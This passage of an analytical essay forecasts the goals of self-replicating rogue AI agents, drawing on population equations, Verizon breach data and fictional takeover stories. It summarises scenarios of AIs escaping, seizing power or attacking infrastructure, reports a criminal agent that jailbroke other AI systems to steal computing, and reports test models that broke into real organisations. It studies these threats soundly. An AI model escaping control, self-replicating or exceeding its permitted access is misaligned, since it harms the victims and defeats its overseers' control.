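Over this period, the number of destructive agents depends more on their removal rate than on how many are launched. Doubling the launches doubles their number, however long the process runs, while halving the removal rate multiplies it by more than ten because the extra survivors keep copying themselves. Raising the copying rate would have the same effect as lowering the removal rate by the same amount, since only the difference between the two rates enters the equation.

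The result depends on how long the population has been growing. After two weeks, halving the removal of destructive agents would have raised their number by only about 16%. Forecasters should therefore focus on who is launching agents when estimating shares in the first month, and on growth and removal when estimating them over the first year.

Launch rates could still be the larger source of error if they are much harder to guess. Ten times as many destructive launches would raise the destructive category's share to about 23%, nearly the same as halving its removal rate would, and a tenfold error is plausible when guessing how many people will do something unprecedented. But removal rates are also uncertain. In the study of the Mirai botnet, they were about 6% a day among business customers and 18% among quarantined customers, for the same malware and internet provider. That is a difference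 of 12 points, and a lasting difference of 2.1 points is enough to turn equal numbers into 70 to 3.

Conversion at a rate of one in 1,000 a day doubles the destructive share. Money earners are so numerous that by the end about 62 of them turn destructive each day, while people launch only three destructive agents a day. The 3% figure is the least secure of the four because a small category's share is very sensitive to conversion from a large one.

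### Copies, computing power or harm

So far, every running copy has counted as one agent. If each cyberwarfare agent had four times as much computing power as each of the other agents, the 20% of copies in that category would have half of the population's computing power. If each had five times as much, they would have 56% and the money earners would have 39%.

Expected harm gives another ranking. Suppose each money earner steals an average of $10 a day, so all 70,000 take about $256 million a year. Suppose also that each destructive agent has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The 3,000 destructive agents would then do $300 million of expected harm a year, more than all the money earners together. At a chance of one in ten million, the figure would be $30 million, and at one in 100,000, it would be $3 billion. Nobody can measure such a small probability,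 so a ranking by expected harm depends mostly on guesses about rare disasters.

The history of worms gives some reason to expect that a few cases would do most of the damage. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* puts the damage from worms such as NotPetya, which was Russian, and WannaCry, which investigators attribute to North Korea, at tens of billions of dollars. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue when criminals used Mirai against its PlayStation Network, according to Engadget. Sony was only one victim, but the gap is still very large. Counting by harm would therefore give states a much larger share than counting by copies.

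The choice of unit matters even more when agents can be hired. In Ånestrand's scenario, somebody sets up a dark-web marketplace called the Black Box, where customers can hire rogue AIs as remote freelancers. If a saboteur hired a money earner there to attack a port, the agent's goal would still place it in the 70%, but the damage would belong with the destructive 3%.

The right unit depends on who will use the estimate. A cloud provider that wants to know how much of its capacity rogue agents are using needs shares of computing power. A police force would do better to count the people who launch agents, since one arrest might stop thousands of copies. An insurer needs expected harm, even if the estimate is poor.

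### What cybercrime records suggest

No one has observed a population of self-replicating agents, so forecasters might look at what human attackers want. The best-known source is Verizon, an American telecoms company that collects anonymised records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025.

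*Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), from the security company Positive Technologies, reports that attackers had a financial motive in 88% of breaches and were spying in 13%. Among attackers from outside the victim organisation, organised criminals accounted for 87% and state-affiliated groups for 15%. Each pair of percentages adds up to more than 100% because some breaches have more than one motive or attacker.

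This looks fairly similar to the forecast of 70% for money and 20% for cyberwarfare, and it supports ranking money first and cyberwarfare second. The shares vary a lot by victim, though. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) lists motives by industry.

| Victims | Financial motive | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 99% | 2% |
| Finance and insurance | 98% | 3% |
| Manufacturing | 87% | 15% |
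| Education | 78% | 21% |

Spying accounts for a fifth of attacks on universities but almost none of those on hospitals, so an estimate of its overall share could be misleading if it relied on only one of these sectors. A count of replicators would have the same problem if most of the captured copies came from one type of network.

The shares also change from year to year. Espionage went from roughly 6% of breaches to 17% to 13% in the last three editions. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the 17% was a rise of 163%, which implies the 6% figure. With more than 18,000 breaches in the latest count of motives, random sampling error would be only about half a percentage point either way. Verizon mainly attributed the jump to 17% to publicly reported espionage cases, so much of the movement may have come from changes in what people reported.

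In the same edition, 74% of incidents involving state-sponsored attackers had an espionage motive and 28% had a financial one. This fits the prediction that cyberwarfare agents would raise some of their own funds, and it is another reason to record several goals for each agent instead of only its main one.

Breach records differ from a census of replicators in several ways:

- They count attacks. An agent that breaks into fifty companies would appear fifty times, and one that earns an honest living would never appear.
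- Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised party. An attack that just knocks a power company offline usually doesn't qualify, so the records are a poor guide to how common destructive goals are.
- Fraud against private individuals falls outside the records, though it is probably one of the easiest ways for an agent to make money.
- A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, while a spy tries never to be noticed. The true share of espionage is probably higher than the recorded one.

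Human attackers also don't copy themselves, so their motives are better evidence about Sᵢ, the launches, than about the population after months of growth and removal. If hostile launchers resembled today's attackers, most new agents would have instructions to make money, and a substantial minority would work for states. How those shares changed afterward would depend on the other terms.

The records are also imperfect evidence about launches, because they count people of very different ability equally. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 attackers that it had acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. It rated fewer than 1% of them, at most seven people or groups, as high or critical risk, based partly on their technical skill. These attackers aren't a sample of likely launchers, since people who wanted to launch a replicator might well use open-weight models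 instead of Anthropic's. But if only a handful of groups can launch an agent that survives, one group's decision could change the shares more than the motives of the several hundred who can't.

### From mischief to profit

The purposes of malicious software have changed over the decades. A graduate student wrote the Morris worm of 1988, one of the first to spread across the internet. It copied itself so fast that many infected machines slowed to a halt, and it had no way of making money. By 2025, 48% of the breaches Verizon recorded involved ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment.

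Profit has clearly become the usual reason to attack computers, though one famous worm and a percentage of recent breaches don't make a proper time series. Governments have also used worms for sabotage, as the United States and Israel did when they attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges with Stuxnet. Profit remains the usual motive even though Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay. The median payment was $139,875, enough to run a hundred agents for ten weeks at $20 a day each.

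If launches of replicators followed the same course, people would launch many of the early ones out of curiosity and most of the later ones to make money. ChaosGPT and Spore.fun would fit that pattern. The miscellaneous and destructive categories might therefore be larger in the first few months than the forecast suggests, then shrink as criminals learned which uses were profitable. The change could also be much quicker than it was for malware, because organised cybercrime already exists and wouldn't have to develop from a hobby.

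Large botnets are a closer comparison, since many machines run copies of the same program. Criminals ran all three of the large botnets discussed earlier, Mirai, Emotet and Kimwolf. But three cases are too few to estimate a percentage, and the list leaves out botnets that stayed small or hidden.

A botnet also needn't have a lasting purpose. Whoever controls it can flood a website with traffic one day and send spam the next, so its uses reflect what the controller wants at the time. But replicators that nobody can redirect would keep their original instructions even after the assigned task stopped making sense.

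Mirai also did much more harm than its controllers needed. According to Engadget, they were attacking the PlayStation Network when they also hit Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites. That cut off Amazon, Reddit, PayPal and other services for many people in the United States and parts of Europe. The Morris worm's damage was also accidental, because it came from copying too fast. An estimate of how many agents have destructive goals would miss both cases, although such accidents could be a large part of the total harm.

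### What other escape scenarios assume

Ånestrand compared four fictional accounts of escaped AIs while planning his own. He said he wasn't trying to judge which was most plausible, but they show how strongly the expected goals depend on how the AI escapes.

In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, an AI called U3 escapes unnoticed while other copies keep working at the company that built it. It stirs up conflict between the United States and China, releases engineered diseases in 30 cities and offers the survivors vaccines in return for surrender. In the next two stories, both mentioned earlier, Clippy eliminates humanity within a month, and ALICE escapes from Google DeepMind and contacts the American president with demands.

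In each of these three stories, all the copies come from one AI and work together. In the equation, seeding happens once and the copies all have the same goal, so that goal's share is 100% from the first day. Any money the AI raises is for its larger project. An investigator who took a random sample of copies would find the same goal in every one.

*AI and Leviathan* is more like Ånestrand's own timeline. In it, several weak AIs leak onto the internet and spread as intelligent malware. Their attacks help push countries to nationalise computing and communications, though the AIs aren't about to destroy the world. Their individual goals hardly matter to the story.

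A split such as 70/20/7/3 therefore assumes that many people launch many agents of limited ability. If one very capable AI escaped first and suppressed its rivals, the shares would mostly reflect whatever goals its training had left it with. Ånestrand's scenario moves from the first situation to the second when Agent-4 escapes in October 2027.

Averaging the two situations gives a misleading answer. Someone who gave a 90% chance to the four-way split and a 10% chance to a single power-seeking AI would get an average of 63% money earners, which is not the share in either situation.

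The three stories about takeover and two about messy proliferation also aren't independent evidence. The writers were choosing situations worth writing about, and Ånestrand had read the other four stories. A population of agents that did modest freelance work and caused minor tax problems would make a dull story, so fiction probably underrates that outcome.

### The forecast and the events of 2026

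In Ånestrand's timeline, the first self-replicating AI appears in early 2026, an open release starts the first wave of rogue agents in the middle of the year, and about 100,000 of them exist by November. Palisade's tests showed in May that the capability had arrived roughly on schedule, at least in laboratories.

In a forum comment, Ånestrand had also expected rogue AIs to lag a few months behind the best closed models, because open-weight models do. That fits Palisade's results, in which the best closed model succeeded far more often than the best open one.

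As far as anyone had publicly reported, the wave had not followed by the end of October 2026. Even if a hundred undetected agents had been running at the start of November, they would have had to double every three days to reach 100,000 by the end of the month. A few hundred agents quietly doing freelance work could escape notice, but 100,000 agents, with 3,000 of them attacking power grids and ports, almost certainly could not.

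The closest thing to a self-replicating agent outside a laboratory came from criminals. Over the summer, the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy server that looked like an exposed AI system. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes how an agent attacked the decoy and sent it a complete set of instructions. The agent's operators had given it more than 70 hacking tools and permission to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The agent looked for other people's AI systems, used a jailbreak to make them treat stealing passwords as ordinary programming work, and installed software that mined cryptocurrency. The victims paid for the computing. Symantec thought the system was designed to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next".

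An agent that passes its instructions to models run by other people works much like a scaffold-only replicator. But designing an agent to support itself doesn't establish that a self-supporting population exists. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but Symantec didn't report how many attackers sent them or how many victims the agent had taken over. Counting addresses, attackers or captured systems would give very different population sizes. The operators may also have kept the ability to stop the agent.

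The agent's purpose was to make money, consistent with the forecast for most replicators. But one case is very weak evidence. The chance that the first replicator discovered would be a money earner is 70% if money earners make up 70% of replicators, and 40% if they make up 40%. An observer who had thought these two shares equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 64%. Even that is probably too high, because the honeypot attracted the kind of agent that hunts for computing power to steal.

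The other incidents of 2026 came from companies' own tests. One involved OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes others, in which Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and broke into the real systems of three organisations. None of these agents started a lasting population, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what such a population would contain.

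### What a miss on timing says about the shares

The shares describe the population once it exists, so they could still be right if it appears later than predicted. But the reason for the delay matters, because different reasons change different terms in the equation.

If agents can't yet earn enough to pay for their computers, money earners lose their supposed growth advantage. The first lasting population would then depend on stolen machines or outside funding, which would favour worms, state agents and perhaps entertaining ones. Some evidence supports this scenario. Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four days, and the agent that Symantec found was designed to steal its computing instead of buying it.

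If defenders remove agents faster than expected, the goals that attract the most attention should lose the most share. If the delay comes from a shortage of launches, the shares could vary widely, because a few early launchers would have a large influence. One reader of the timeline suggested that the starting event might never happen, because a company could use a stronger AI to test whether terrorists could misuse a model before its release, and lobby for a ban if the test showed they could.

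A simpler explanation is that small models still make too many mistakes. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but often failed to combine them. Such mistakes would slow every category without changing the shares much, and would mean the forecast was early by perhaps a year. Anthropic expects small models to overcome the problem by the end of 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months, according to Gulf News.

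A late wave, however, would start from better models. More capable agents could steal better hardware, plan further ahead and put off their real objectives for longer. A forecast of the mix of goals that was right for mid-2026 could therefore be wrong for mid-2027.

The miss should also slightly reduce confidence in the forecast as a whole. The same person estimated the timing, the total and the shares from the same picture of the world, so errors in that picture could affect all three.

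### How to report an estimate

A useful estimate would state its conditions first. "Money earners: 70%" could mean a share of copies or of computing power, in the first month or the second year, and the population could include or exclude military agents that their owners can still recall. A complete version might start, "If at least 10,000 rogue agents are running, and most descend from agents that people launched deliberately, then 150 days after the first wave ..." The probability that these conditions occur should be estimated separately.

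Each share then needs a range. The small changes in the earlier table produced shares from 41% to 70% for money earners, 16% to 40% for cyberwarfare agents and 2% to 24% for destructive agents. Those changes were made one at a time, so allowing for several errors at once would widen the ranges.

It would be better to publish several complete splits than four separate ranges, which would hide that the shares must add up to 100%. Each split would come with a probability and an explanation of the assumptions behind it. One might assume that states launch many agents, another that most agents steal their computers, and a third that a single capable agent escapes.

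Verizon slants the ends of its bars to show 95% confidence intervals, and warns readers not to call one bar bigger than another if the slanted parts overlap. A forecaster of replicators has no sample from which to calculate such an interval, so the range would express a judgement, and the forecaster should tell readers that. Precise central figures are still worth giving, because later events can show that they were wrong.

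The estimate should also name the observations that would change it.

| Observation | Likely change to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Agents reliably earn more than they cost to run, without gifts or publicity | More money earners |
| Most captured agents run on stolen computers | A smaller advantage for money earners |
| Governments admit to launching agents, or investigators trace many to them | More cyberwarfare agents, especially early on |
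| Captured copies have no owner's account in their instructions | More agents that earn only to copy themselves |
| Copies of one agent turn up with different goals | Higher conversion rates and less confidence in every share |
| One AI's copies displace most of the others | Abandon the four-way split |

Once agents were spreading, captured copies would be the most direct evidence. If 3 out of 100 randomly chosen copies had destructive goals, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%. But copies of the same agent usually share its goal, so a hundred copies descended from five launches would be more like a sample of five. Investigators would need to record which copies were related as well as each one's goal.

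Two counts taken some time apart would be much more useful than one. If money earners outnumbered destructive agents by 20 to 1 in one month and by 40 to 1 thirty days later, the money earners' growth rate would be about 2.3 percentage points a day higher, provided that launches and conversions were negligible. Tracing new arrivals separately would test that condition and begin to show whether some goals were common because they spread well or because people kept launching agents to pursue them.
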